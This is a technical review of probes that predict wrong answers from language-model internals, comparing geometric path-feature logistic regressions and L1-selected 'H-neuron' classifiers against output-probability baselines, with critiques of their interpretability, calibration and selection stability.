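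path fraction = (‖u₁‖ + … + ‖uₖ‖) / (‖u₁‖ + … + ‖u_end‖)

Turning concerns the angle between one step and the next. The consecutive cosine is cos(uₖ, uₖ₋₁), and the curvature is 1 − cos(uₖ, uₖ₋₁).

Other features relate the steps to the running sum. Cumulative coherence compares the straight-line distance from the start with the length walked:

coherence = ‖Sₖ‖ / (‖u₁‖ + … + ‖uₖ‖)

It equals 1 for a straight path and approaches 0 when the steps cancel out. Update-state alignment measures whether a new step points the same way as the sum so far.

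Endpoint alignment features measure how early the path heads toward its final position. "Direction to final" is cos(Sₖ, S_end), and "update to final" is cos(uₖ, S_end).

A path of three steps in two dimensions is enough to see how these behave.

| Layer | Step | Running sum | Path fraction | Consecutive cosine | Curvature | Coherence | Direction to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.25 | – | – | 1 | 0.6 |
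| 2 | (0, 4) | (3, 4) | 0.58 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 3 | (3, 4) | (6, 8) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 1 |

The path makes a right-angle turn at layer 2, where its coherence drops, but by then the running sum already points exactly toward the endpoint.

Doubling every step would leave all these numbers unchanged, so the features don't depend on the overall scale of a model's activations. Rotating the whole path wouldn't change them either, because they use only the lengths of the steps and the angles between them. Unlike SAPLMA and the raw-neuron probes, a probe that uses these features therefore can't learn that a particular direction in the hidden state goes with wrong answers.

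### The regression and its inputs

The probe predicts errors, so its output q is the probability that the answer is wrong, and the confidence score is 1 − q. Let m be the MSP and φⱼ one feature at one layer. The regression is

log( q / (1 − q) ) = b + w₀m + Σⱼ wⱼφⱼ + Σⱼ vⱼmφⱼ

Each feature enters once by itself and once multiplied by MSP. A 32-layer model supplies about 640 inputs, roughly half of them features and half products. (A complete grid of eleven features and eleven products at each of 32 layers would have 704.)

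The products allow the same geometry to count differently for confident and hesitant answers. The effective weight of feature j is wⱼ + m·vⱼ, where m is the MSP. If wⱼ = 0.1 and vⱼ = 0.5, the feature has a weight of 0.3 when MSP is 0.4 and 0.55 when MSP is 0.9. The second regression in the Bayesian Linear Lens can't do this because it only adds MSP to a finished score. Fitting everything in one regression also avoids training a second stage on scores that the first stage produced for its own training data.

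Eusebi and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each model and dataset. They tried 64 settings on the training questions and kept the one with the lowest AURC on the validation questions. Ten settings were pure L1, with C between 0.0003 and 10. The other 54 were elastic nets that combined nine values of C from 0.001 to 10 with six mixing ratios ρ from 0.10 to 0.95. This range is much wider than that of the nine combinations for the Bayesian Linear Lens. With a weak penalty, such as C = 10 and ρ = 0.10, the probe could keep most of its weights and so not be sparse.

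Selecting by AURC favours settings that keep errors out of the most confident answers, because each wrong answer adds to the error rate at every cut-off that includes it. Among 1,000 answers, a wrong one ranked first adds 0.75 points to AURC (multiplied by 100, as in all the figures below), one ranked in the middle adds 0.07, and one ranked last adds almost nothing.

Class-balanced fitting gave errors as a group the same total weight as correct answers, however rare the errors were, which shifts the fitted probabilities away from the real error rate. The data splits and the fitting both used a single random seed, so there is no measure of how much the results would vary on another split. Gaps of a few tenths of a point are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

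### Results on nine models and five datasets

The nine models range from Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen2.5-72B. The five datasets, all in multiple-choice form, are MMLU, CosmosQA (reading comprehension that needs common sense), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), HaluDial (dialogue) and HaluSum (summarisation).

The full probe had a lower AURC than MSP in 41 of the 45 model-dataset pairs. In the other four, it was worse by less than 0.2 points. The table gives results on all five datasets for a small and a large model. "Geometry alone" is the probe without MSP or its products, and the dense network is a comparison probe described below.

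| Model | Dataset | MSP | Geometry alone | Full sparse probe | Dense network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 26.47 | 25.62 | 22.6 | 24.64 |
| | CosmosQA | 3.85 | 4.46 | 3.58 | 3.73 |
| | HellaSwag | 30.14 | 30.45 | 26.8 | 25.51 |
| | HaluDial | 29.07 | 23.98 | 22.4 | 19.93 |
| | HaluSum | 42.19 | 21.77 | 21.13 | 13.02 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 7.25 | 5.53 | 5.2 | 5.91 |
| | CosmosQA | 1.85 | 1.09 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
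| | HellaSwag | 4.57 | 1.82 | 1.8 | 1.76 |
| | HaluDial | 16.96 | 9.64 | 9.4 | 7.83 |
| | HaluSum | 25.56 | 8.81 | 8.8 | 5.74 |

The largest reduction was 21.83 points, for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, where AURC fell from 50.51 with MSP to 28.68. MSP was an unusually weak baseline there. A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the model's error rate, so an AURC of 50.51 beats chance only if the model got more than half of the questions wrong. All five pairs where MSP's AURC was above 40 had reductions of at least 11 points.

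Across all 45 pairs, the rank correlation between MSP's AURC and the improvement was 0.78. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the improvement is MSP's AURC minus the probe's, so a baseline of 2 can fall by at most 2. The pattern is weaker for relative improvements. On HellaSwag, the probe cut AURC by about 60% for Qwen2.5-72B, where MSP was already good, and by only 5% for Llama-3.2-3B, where it was poor. Still, the correlation agrees with Dakhmouche and colleagues' finding on Qwen3-8B that a probe helps most when the output probabilities rank answers badly.

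Geometry alone beat MSP in 35 pairs, so the path carries information about errors. For the largest models, adding MSP to geometry helped little, lowering AURC for the Qwen2.5-72B probe by at most about 0.3 points. Combining the two helped the smaller Llama models more. On HellaSwag, geometry alone was slightly worse than MSP for Llama-3.1-8B, but the combination was more than three points better than either alone.

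Eusebi and colleagues also sorted answers into bands of similar MSP and computed AUROC within each band. MSP scored between 0.5 and 0.6 outside the top band, and the probe did better in nearly all bands. MSP's low scores are unsurprising, since answers in the same band differ little in MSP by construction. The probe's higher scores show that the path helps identify wrong answers even among those to which the model gave about the same probability.

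### Against a dense network

The comparison probe is a small neural network that receives the hidden states of every layer and the eleven features, and learns how much weight to give each layer. Eusebi and colleagues call it the "ceiling" because it should indicate how much information about errors the activations contain. They report that the sparse probe matches or beats it in 24 of the 45 pairs and comes within two points in another six.

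Going by the published AURCs, the sparse probe is clearly better than the dense network in eight pairs and equal to within rounding in six more. The count of 24 "matches" is generous because it also includes ten pairs in which the sparse probe is worse by up to 0.63 points. The result is still respectable for a linear model with a few hundred inputs, but the dense network is better more often than it is worse. The sparse probe's wins also depend on MSP, without which geometry beats the dense network in only two pairs.

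The dense network does better than the sparse probe on HaluDial and HaluSum for all nine models, with the widest gaps on HaluSum. For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluSum, the sparse probe halves MSP's AURC from 42.19 to 21.13, but the dense network reaches 13.02. The dense network's lead over the sparse probe on HaluSum is between 8 and 15 points for the four models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and about 3 points for the five larger ones.

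One explanation for the HaluSum gap is that the geometric features discard useful information. If wrong choices of summary push the hidden state in a characteristic direction, the dense network can detect it, but lengths and relative angles can't reveal it. Another explanation is that errors depend on combinations of features that a weighted sum can't express. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations because the two probes differ in inputs, form and sparsity. An L2-penalised regression on the same 640 inputs would show how much performance is lost to sparsity alone, and an elastic net on the hidden states would show how much is lost to the geometric summary. Until someone runs these tests, the gap isn't evidence against sparse probes as such.

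### What the coefficient maps are said to show

Eusebi and colleagues present interpretability as the main attraction of their method. A weight on "how far the path has turned by layer 20" refers to something a reader can describe, whereas a weight on a single hidden-state coordinate means little. They arrange the weights in a map, with features along one axis and depth along the other, and interpret it as an account of how errors develop.

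For Qwen2.5-14B on HaluSum, the strongest weights are in the last quarter of the network. Errors are associated with unusually large late steps, late steps that point the same way as the step before, and steps that go against the running sum. Eusebi and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on an answer too early and then overcorrecting. On CosmosQA, the weights are spread across all depths. The strongest is on the share of mid-network movement at right angles to the endpoint, which they interpret as the path drifting sideways.

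Another map covers confident answers by Llama-3.2-3B. Eusebi and colleagues took the 30% of answers with the highest MSP and paired errors with correct answers whose MSP was within 0.02. They multiplied the difference in each feature by its effective weight to get that feature's contribution to the difference between the two scores. On both HaluSum and HaluDial, the contributions were concentrated in the second half of the network, and the size of the steps mattered most. The map averages only the 100 pairs with the largest gaps among those the probe got right, so it shows what the probe relies on when it succeeds but does not measure how often it succeeds.

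The weight on "direction to final" at 50% to 60% of the network's depth doesn't fit well with the explanation that HaluSum errors come from settling too early. Its sign means that paths already aligned with their endpoint by then were less likely to end in an error, while that explanation predicts they would be more likely to. The clearest example of early alignment in a wrong answer comes from a different dataset, in a comparison of one right and one wrong MMLU answer by Qwen2.5-14B, both with an MSP of about 0.97. In the wrong answer, the path had already lined up with its endpoint in the first third of the network, about three standard deviations more than average. This comparison can illustrate the pattern, but two answers are too few to establish it.

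More generally, it is hard to infer a mechanism from regression weights. Each weight describes how the prediction changes with one feature while the others stay fixed, but features from neighbouring layers usually change together. To learn whether a large step in a late layer causes an error, a researcher would have to intervene, for example by shrinking that step and checking whether the model's answer changes.

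### The same feature twice

The map has a weakness even as a description of the probe, and it is clearest in two of the eleven features. Consecutive cosine and curvature always sum to one, so after standardisation each is the exact negative of the other.

This is Zou and Hastie's case of identical features, with the sign of one feature flipped. If the score should rise by 0.4 for each standard deviation of cosine, the weights on cosine and curvature could be 0.4 and 0, 0 and −0.4, or 0.2 and −0.2. Any amount of L2 penalty selects the even split. Under L1 alone, one map could show a strong effect of cosine and none of curvature, another could show the reverse, and the two solutions would be equally correct.

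*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that the L1 solution, including for logistic regression, is unique with probability one when the features come from a continuous distribution, even if they far outnumber the examples. The guarantee doesn't cover discrete features or features computed from other features, such as curvature, which is computed from cosine. In an example with five observations and ten features, two algorithms minimised the same L1 objective but selected different sets of features, one with four and the other with three.

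Tibshirani proves that this ambiguity has limits in linear regression. All L1 solutions make the same predictions and have the same total absolute weight, and no feature has a positive weight in one solution and a negative weight in another. The possible splits of 0.4 follow this pattern. A reader can therefore trust that a late step in the same direction as the last one raises the predicted risk on HaluSum, but can't rely on the cosine cell's brightness to measure the size of the effect.

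In practice, the solver probably determines how the weight is split between two standardised features that are mirror images of each other. Eusebi and colleagues used the saga solver, which updates all the weights together, starting from zero. It should move the two weights by equal and opposite amounts and finish at 0.2 and −0.2, even under pure L1. Coordinate descent would tend to give the whole 0.4 to whichever feature came first. With the even split, one fact about the path occupies two cells at half strength, so it looks weaker than an equally important feature that has no mirror image.

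The products with MSP create another overlap. Because cosine and curvature sum to one, their products with MSP sum to MSP:

m·cosine + m·curvature = m

MSP is itself an input, so it can affect the score directly or through the two products. Suppose geometry is irrelevant and MSP alone should have a weight of −0.6. A weight of −0.4 on MSP and −0.2 on each product gives the same scores. On unscaled inputs, this raises the sum of absolute weights from 0.6 to 0.8 but lowers the sum of squares from 0.36 to 0.24. A pure L1 penalty therefore keeps the full weight on MSP, while an elastic net with ρ = 0.10, the lowest ratio in the grid, puts about −0.44 on MSP and −0.16 on each product.

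The effect is much larger across layers because the identity holds at every layer where the two features exist. With 31 such layers, the same elastic net would leave only −0.14 on MSP and spread the rest over 62 products at about −0.015 each, with absolute weights adding up to 0.92. A map of this probe would show a broad band of interactions between confidence and geometry, although by assumption the geometry contributed nothing. Standardising the inputs changes these numbers, but the L2 part of the penalty is still smaller when the weight is spread out.

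Eusebi and colleagues report that the features and their products have roughly equal shares of the total absolute weight. The products' share could include some of MSP's own effect, because multiplying MSP by any feature that varies little from question to question gives a near-copy of MSP.

Neighbouring layers have a milder version of this issue. The path fractions at layers 20 and 21, for example, are highly correlated because they differ by a single step. The elastic net limits how much the weights of similar features can differ. In a talk on the method, Zou extended this bound from squared error to any loss with a bounded slope, which includes the log loss of logistic regression. An elastic net therefore tends to give neighbouring layers similar weights, and a smooth band on the map may partly reflect the penalty. With an L1 penalty alone, the same data could have produced a few isolated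 bright cells.

None of this affects the AURC results, which depend only on the predictions. Dropping curvature would remove both exact overlaps without losing information. For any overlaps that remain, Tibshirani gives a method for computing each feature's lowest and highest weight across all the L1 solutions, and a map could show that range instead of a single value.

### Multiple choice, one task at a time

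The experiments cover only questions with a fixed set of options, where the whole answer is at one token position. A free-text answer has many positions, each with its own path through the layers, so a developer would have to pick one path or combine them.

Geometric features may also work for longer answers if the path runs from token to token instead of layer to layer. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) used a logistic regression on such paths to predict whether a written chain of reasoning would end in a correct answer. For models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the AUROCs were 0.88, 0.85 and 0.90 on complete responses, and already 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 after the first 20% of the response. But the test used just 86 questions with three responses each, and for most questions the three were all right or all wrong. A probe that only recognised hard questions would therefore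 do well on this test, and we would expect its AUROC to be high early in the response, as it was here.

Each of the 45 probes also works for only one model and task. In a preliminary experiment, Eusebi and colleagues trained the probe on four datasets and tested it on the fifth, and it beat MSP in only some cases. Azizian and colleagues found that the directions in hidden states that separate right from wrong answers differ between tasks. Geometric features might have avoided this problem because they ignore absolute direction, but the maps for HaluSum and CosmosQA suggest that the shape of the path associated with errors also differs between tasks. Developers will probably need to collect new labels to use the probe on a new kind of question.

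The paper's title refers to calibrated uncertainty, but its main measure is AURC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The abstract also describes the gains as increasing with the baseline's "miscalibration", but they increase with MSP's AURC. The results support using the probe to decide which answers to check by hand. A developer would need to recalibrate the probe's output and measure its ECE or Brier score on new questions before showing it to users as a percentage.

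## H-Neurons: an L1 classifier over every feed-forward neuron

Eusebi and colleagues reduce each layer to eleven numbers before fitting the regression. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead gives an L1-penalised classifier one feature for every neuron in every feed-forward block. In this section, a neuron is one unit of the block's expanded vector, not a coordinate of the hidden state. Even a small model has hundreds of thousands of these neurons, and the penalty removes nearly all of them from the classifier. The classifier predicts hallucination, meaning a wrong answer stated as fact. H-neurons are the neurons with positive weights, so a larger contribution from one of them raises the predicted risk.

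### CETT, the contribution of one neuron

A neuron's activation alone is a poor guide to its effect. The feed-forward block multiplies each activation by a fixed output vector, and if that vector is very short, even a high activation changes little. Write zⱼ for the activation of neuron j at some token and vⱼ for its output vector. The block's output h is the sum over all its neurons:

h = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + z₃v₃ + …

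Gao and colleagues measure a neuron's contribution by the length of its own term relative to the length of the whole sum:

CETTⱼ = ‖zⱼvⱼ‖ / ‖h‖ = |zⱼ| · ‖vⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

Here is a block with three neurons and a two-dimensional output.

| Neuron | Activation | Output vector | Contribution | Length | CETT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (6, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.6 |
| B | −2 | (0, −3) | (0, 6) | 6 | 1.2 |
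| C | 4 | (0, −0.5) | (0, −2) | 2 | 0.4 |

The contributions add up to (3, 4), which has length 5. Neuron C has the highest activation but the lowest CETT. The CETT values sum to 2.2, so they aren't shares of a total. B's exceeds 1 because C cancels part of what B adds. CETT also ignores the direction of a contribution, so in a real block with thousands of neurons, reversing the sign of one activation would barely change that neuron's CETT.

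CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to measure how much of a block's output comes from its weak neurons combined. In LLaMA-2 7B, about 70% of the neurons, the weakest ones, had a joint CETT of only 0.2, so a program could skip them to save computation. Gao and colleagues apply the same ratio to one neuron at a time.

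Using CETT may not matter much for prediction. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so its length only rescales the feature, and standardising the features would cancel that rescaling. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared CETT with the simpler raw activation on medical questions in four models in *Readable but Not Controllable*, and the AUROCs were within 0.003 of each other in almost every case.

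### Choosing and labelling the answers

The training questions came from TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Each model answered every question ten times with random sampling. Gao and colleagues kept a question only if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong, and left out questions the model declined to answer. This filter removed lucky guesses and occasional slips, leaving 1,000 questions with consistently right ("faithful") answers and 1,000 with consistently wrong ones.

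In the response "The capital of Australia is Sydney", only the last word is wrong. Averaging a neuron's CETT over the whole sentence would dilute any signal at that word, so Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the tokens that contain the answer. They averaged each neuron's CETT over those tokens, and separately over the rest of the response. They report in the notes to their code that using the answer tokens gave higher accuracy than using all output tokens. This method requires an extra call to a language model for every answer, including new answers that a user wants scored.

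Each response supplies two training examples, labelled as follows (1 means hallucination).

| Response | Answer tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0 | 0 |
| Hallucinated | 1 | 0 |

The faithful answers keep the classifier from selecting neurons that respond to any factual claim, and the other tokens keep it from selecting neurons involved in writing sentences in general. (The paper's formula swaps the two labels for answer tokens, but its text makes the intended labels clear.) At test time, the classifier receives only the answer tokens.

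### Fitting the classifier and setting C

The classifier minimises the summed log loss plus λ Σ|wⱼ|, where λ = 1/C. Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, which gives 348,160 features for 4,000 training examples. About 35 of these neurons, or 0.10 per thousand, are H-neurons. L1 can select at most one feature per training example, or 4,000 here, which is far more than 35, so the strength of the penalty determined the number of H-neurons.

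Gao and colleagues chose the value of C that maximized the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out answers and the language model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The TriviaQA performance falls if the selected set includes neurons that the model needs for other purposes. This criterion suits their intervention experiments, in which amplifying H-neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises, misleading context and harmful requests. But it means that the number of H-neurons isn't an estimate of how many neurons the best predictor would use.

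That number can change a lot with C. In an independent replication on Gemma-3-4B, *Current results* lists 38 neurons with positive weights and a test accuracy of 76.5%, while *Anchor 1 appendix* lists 219 such neurons at C = 3.0.

### Six models against random neurons

Gao and colleagues tested six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each, they compared the H-neurons with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The TriviaQA test set had as many right answers as wrong ones, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Each model answered each test question only once, so the test set included questions the model would answer inconsistently if asked repeatedly. The training set had excluded such questions.

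The H-neurons made up between 0.01 and 0.35 per thousand of all feed-forward neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, that would be 5 to 161 neurons. For Gemma-3-27B, accuracy on TriviaQA was 83.6% with H-neurons and 65.2% with random ones. This is a large improvement, but random neurons already beat guessing by 15 percentage points, compared with 34 for the H-neurons.

Gao and colleagues then applied the TriviaQA classifiers, without retraining, to NQ-Open (general questions from web searches), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and questions about invented entities. The H-neurons generally kept their advantage. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) replicated the detection result on two 4-billion-parameter models. They cite original accuracy gaps of about 15 points on TriviaQA and BioASQ and 11 on NQ-Open.

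Llama-3.1-8B was an exception on invented entities. Its H-neurons reached only 43.1% accuracy, below both the random neurons and chance. The scores may have ranked the responses badly, or the threshold learned on TriviaQA may just have been wrong for these questions. Azaria and Mitchell had the same threshold problem with sentences that their model had written. An AUROC for Llama on the invented entities would distinguish the two explanations.

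The classifiers also transfer better between sets of factual questions than between very different tasks. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained similar L1 classifiers on six domains, including law, finance and computer code. Average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains.

### What the random neurons leave open

The comparison with random neurons shows that L1 selected unusually informative neurons for a set of that size, but not that the other neurons have little to add. If the signal is spread across much of the network, a few dozen random neurons will capture only part of it, and a carefully selected set of the same size will easily outperform them.

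Two later studies suggest that the signal is spread out in this way. Vankadaru and colleagues varied the number of neurons taken from the best layer of each model. Selected neurons beat random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and the two performed equally well by about 300. With 500 random neurons from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best probe.

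Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, ranked neurons by how far their average contributions differed between right and wrong answers. Their features came from the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. With thousands of neurons, random sets did slightly better than the top-ranked ones in all three models (0.768 against 0.753 for Llama-3-8B). They then tried sets of 4 to 256 neurons on TriviaQA, drawing the random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones. Early layers contain little of the signal, so a random set drawn from the whole network can do worse just because it includes too many early neurons. The selected neurons did better at every size, especially in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, selection gave no advantage at any size for Qwen2.5-7B.

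Gemma-3-4B's roughly 35 H-neurons are in the range where selection helps most and random neurons are the weakest baseline. A dense probe on all the neurons would be a harder test. Gao and colleagues mention this comparison only in the notes to their code, where they write that an L2 penalty typically adds 1–3% to accuracy over L1. They recommend L2 for people who only want to detect hallucinations and L1 for those who want a short list of neurons to study.

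A comparison with random neurons also doesn't test whether a probe improves on the model's output probabilities. Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared a linear probe on their selected neurons with several output-based scores on TriviaQA, including the lowest logit among the answer's tokens (a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability). The probe's AUROC was higher than the lowest logit's for Mistral-7B (0.802 against 0.625), almost equal for Llama-3-8B (0.768 against 0.763) and slightly lower for Qwen2.5-7B (0.742 against 0.749). Their probe differs from the H-neuron classifier in its features, penalty and token position, but these results are a reason to compare H-neurons with the same baseline.

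### Why the output isn't yet a confidence score

The H-neuron classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, and one minus that number resembles a confidence score. Gao and colleagues use the output only to detect hallucinations. They report accuracy and, in one experiment, AUROC, but no calibration measure such as ECE or the Brier score. Several of their choices, though reasonable for finding neurons, make the number unreliable as a probability.

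The first problem is the balanced training data. Derogar Odolou and colleagues found that between 23% and 35% of the answers they labelled on their TriviaQA test questions were wrong, depending on the model, but a classifier trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers learns an error rate of 50%. If it catches 83.6% of wrong answers and passes 83.6% of right ones, then 83.6% of the answers it flags in a balanced set are wrong. But if only 250 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 209 of them along with 123 of the 750 right ones, so only 63% of its flags are correct. The fitted probabilities also overstate the chance that an answer is wrong, although correcting for the true error rate can fix this part of the problem.

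The consistency filter causes a different distortion. It limits the training data to questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, so nothing in the fitting encourages a score near 0.6 for a question that the model gets right six times out of ten. As a result, many of the classifier's scores are likely to be too extreme.

The labels for non-answer tokens can push scores down. Half of the training examples are averages over tokens outside the answer, all labelled 0. For a new feature vector x, the classifier therefore estimates

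P(x comes from answer tokens) × P(the answer is wrong, given x and that it comes from answer tokens)

A user only needs the second factor, because every vector at test time comes from answer tokens. If x has an 80% probability of coming from an answer token and such answers are wrong 60% of the time, the score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and a threshold of 0.5 would accept the answer. This may be why Gao and colleagues recommend training only on answer tokens for the highest accuracy.

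The scores also depend on the scale of the activations. Gao and colleagues applied their classifiers to the base versions of the six models, before instruction tuning. They expected activation sizes to differ, making the old threshold unreliable, so they used AUROC instead. It was well above chance on all three factual datasets, which shows that the scores still ranked answers usefully. But a score of 0.7 may not have meant the same thing in a base model as in its instruction-tuned version.

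A score from feed-forward neurons could still be calibrated. Vankadaru and colleagues trained a dense probe on one layer's neurons without balancing the data, and its ECE was between 0.020 and 0.040 in all four models. However, they pooled four datasets with very different error rates, so a probe could get a low ECE just by identifying the dataset. For the medical model Meditron-7B, about 5% of answers were wrong on one dataset and 74% on another. Giving every answer its dataset's error rate would produce a Brier score of 0.163 for Meditron, and the probe's was 0.161. For PMC-LLaMA-7B, another medical model, the probe was slightly worse than this baseline, at 0.171 against 0.168. The probe clearly added information about individual answers only for Llama-3.1-8B (0.119 against 0.153) and, by a smaller margin, BioMistral-7B (0.174 against 0.194).

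## Whether the same neurons are selected twice

Gao and colleagues took each model's list of H-neurons from a single fitted classifier. A fit on a different sample of questions could give a different list, because L1 chooses almost arbitrarily among correlated features. Cavus and colleagues (2026) refitted the H-neuron classifier on resampled data and on other datasets, then compared the neurons it kept. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, used resampling as part of the selection and kept only neurons that were selected in most of the fits.

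### Repeating the H-neuron procedure

Cavus and colleagues used Gemma 3 4B, one of the six models in the original study, and MedGemma 4B, a medical version which also has 348,160 feed-forward neurons. They took 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open and, as in the original study, kept only those with consistently right or consistently wrong answers. They judged the answers with a text-matching rule and counted refusals as wrong. They then fitted a separate L1 classifier for each dataset at C = 1 and called every neuron with a nonzero weight, positive or negative, an H-neuron.

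The last column gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on right answers and the accuracy on wrong ones, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Dataset | Neurons kept | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 0.712 |
| | BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 0.916 |
| | NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 0.629 |
| MedGemma 4B | TriviaQA | 4 | 0.735 | 0.658 |
| | BioASQ | 7 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
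| | NQ-Open | 2 | 0.612 | 0.532 |

A handful of neurons ranks answers very well on BioASQ, fairly well on TriviaQA and poorly on NQ-Open. Counting refusals as wrong answers may explain part of the BioASQ result. If the models often declined to answer biomedical questions, a classifier could identify many of the "wrong" answers just by recognising refusals.

Cavus and colleagues write that their detection results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare different quantities. Their gap is the distance between AUROC and 0.5, while the original gap is the difference in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons. They also attribute the original figures, which are for Gemma 3 4B, to a different model family. Balanced accuracy is fairer to compare with the original accuracy, since the original test sets had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The new TriviaQA classifier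 scored 71% on TriviaQA, 78% on BioASQ and 65% on NQ-Open, against 77%, 71% and 71% for the classifier of Gao and colleagues. So detection replicates at roughly the original level, with about a quarter as many neurons.

### Similar neurons left out of the list

The replication includes five diagnostics, four of which have a stated criterion for concern. The first looks for the unselected neuron that correlates most strongly with each selected one. For Gemma, 19 of 22 selected neurons had an unselected partner with a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value: 7 of 10 on TriviaQA, all 8 on BioASQ and all 4 on NQ-Open. The threshold for concern was about 30% of neurons. (The TriviaQA diagnostics come from a separate run that kept 10 neurons and had an AUROC of 0.820.)

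Chance can't explain correlations this high, because with 1,000 training answers and roughly bell-shaped values, the best match among 348,160 unrelated neurons would have a correlation of only about 0.15. Still, two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only 49% of their variance, so they are not duplicates. The highest correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.97, and only those near the top of that range imply that one neuron could replace the other. It would also help to know how many neurons in general have a partner above 0.7, because if most do, this diagnostic would flag almost any selection.

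In a related diagnostic, Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier with an L2 penalty, took the neurons with the largest weights, as many as L1 had kept, and compared the two sets. The overlap was 1 of 10 neurons on TriviaQA, 2 of 8 on BioASQ and 0 of 4 on NQ-Open, far below the paper's 50% threshold.

Correlated features alone could produce this disagreement. Suppose 20 near-identical neurons should have a total weight of 1 and a separate neuron should have 0.2. L2 gives each of the 20 about 0.05, so the separate neuron ranks first. L1 may put nearly all of that total on one of the 20, which then ranks first. The two probes could still give almost the same scores. The L2 comparison is therefore mostly another sign of correlation and adds little independent evidence against the list.

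### Overlap between resampled fits

Refitting on resampled data is a more direct test. A bootstrap sample draws as many answers as the original dataset, with replacement, so some answers appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. Cavus and colleagues fitted the classifier to five such samples per dataset and compared the selected sets in pairs using the Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

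J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average was 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ and 0.45 on NQ-Open, all below the threshold of 0.7.

Jaccard values look low even when most neurons recur. Two sets of ten that share eight neurons contain twelve different neurons, so their Jaccard value is 8/12 = 0.67. For two sets of equal size with Jaccard value J, the fraction of each set that recurs is 2J/(1 + J), which is 64% on TriviaQA, 82% on BioASQ and 62% on NQ-Open. The threshold is also stricter for small sets. Two sets of four that share three neurons score only 0.6, so at the size of the NQ-Open selection only an identical set would pass.

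Vaddi and Vaddi found nearly the same level of agreement, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467 across 60 classifiers, each refitted with five random seeds. They took this as evidence of a genuine signal, while Cavus and colleagues took similar values as a warning. Both readings are reasonable. Two random sets of ten neurons would share 0.0003 neurons on average, so the selection is far from random. But if a third of the list changes with the sample, finding a neuron on it is weak evidence that that neuron matters.

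Selection can be steadier when labels are less scarce. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) trained a probe to tell AI-written text from human text, using L1 to select from 9,216 hidden-state coordinates of BERT, a small, older language model. They had 7,500 texts for each of six text generators and refitted the probe 15 times for each generator. The average Jaccard similarity was between 0.67 and 0.76, and each fit selected 58 to 85 coordinates. Their probe had about 1.5 candidates per training text, compared with at least 174 per answer for the H-neuron classifier.

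The comparison favours BERT, however, because Blicharz and Grunwald chose the penalty and the sample size to make the overlap high. Any two of their training sets also shared 75% to 80% of their texts, while two bootstrap samples share about 63% of their distinct answers.

### Different neurons, working probes

Cavus and colleagues also compared the neurons selected on different datasets. The TriviaQA run kept 10 neurons and the BioASQ run kept 8, with 4 in common. The two sets together contain 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different neurons, so their Jaccard similarity is 4/14 = 0.286. The table also gives each classifier's AUROC on the other dataset in the pair, without retraining.

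| Datasets A and B | Shared neurons | Jaccard | Trained on A, tested on B | Trained on B, tested on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, BioASQ | 4 | 0.286 | 0.868 | 0.626 |
| TriviaQA, NQ-Open | 1 | 0.077 | 0.721 | 0.684 |
| BioASQ, NQ-Open | 0 | 0 | 0.646 | 0.809 |

The BioASQ and NQ-Open classifiers share no neurons, yet the NQ-Open classifier ranks BioASQ answers with an AUROC of 0.809. The TriviaQA classifier does slightly better on NQ-Open (0.721) than the classifier trained on that dataset (0.702 in the same set of runs). Separate groups of neurons must carry overlapping information about whether an answer is right.

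The low overlap is weaker evidence than it appears that each dataset has its own hallucination neurons. Two fits on resampled TriviaQA data have an average similarity of only 0.47, so 0.47 is a more sensible benchmark than 1 for comparing TriviaQA with another dataset. A similarity of 0.286 is a moderate drop from that. The NQ-Open similarities of 0.077 and 0, compared with 0.45 within NQ-Open, suggest a larger difference, but they are based on only four selected neurons.

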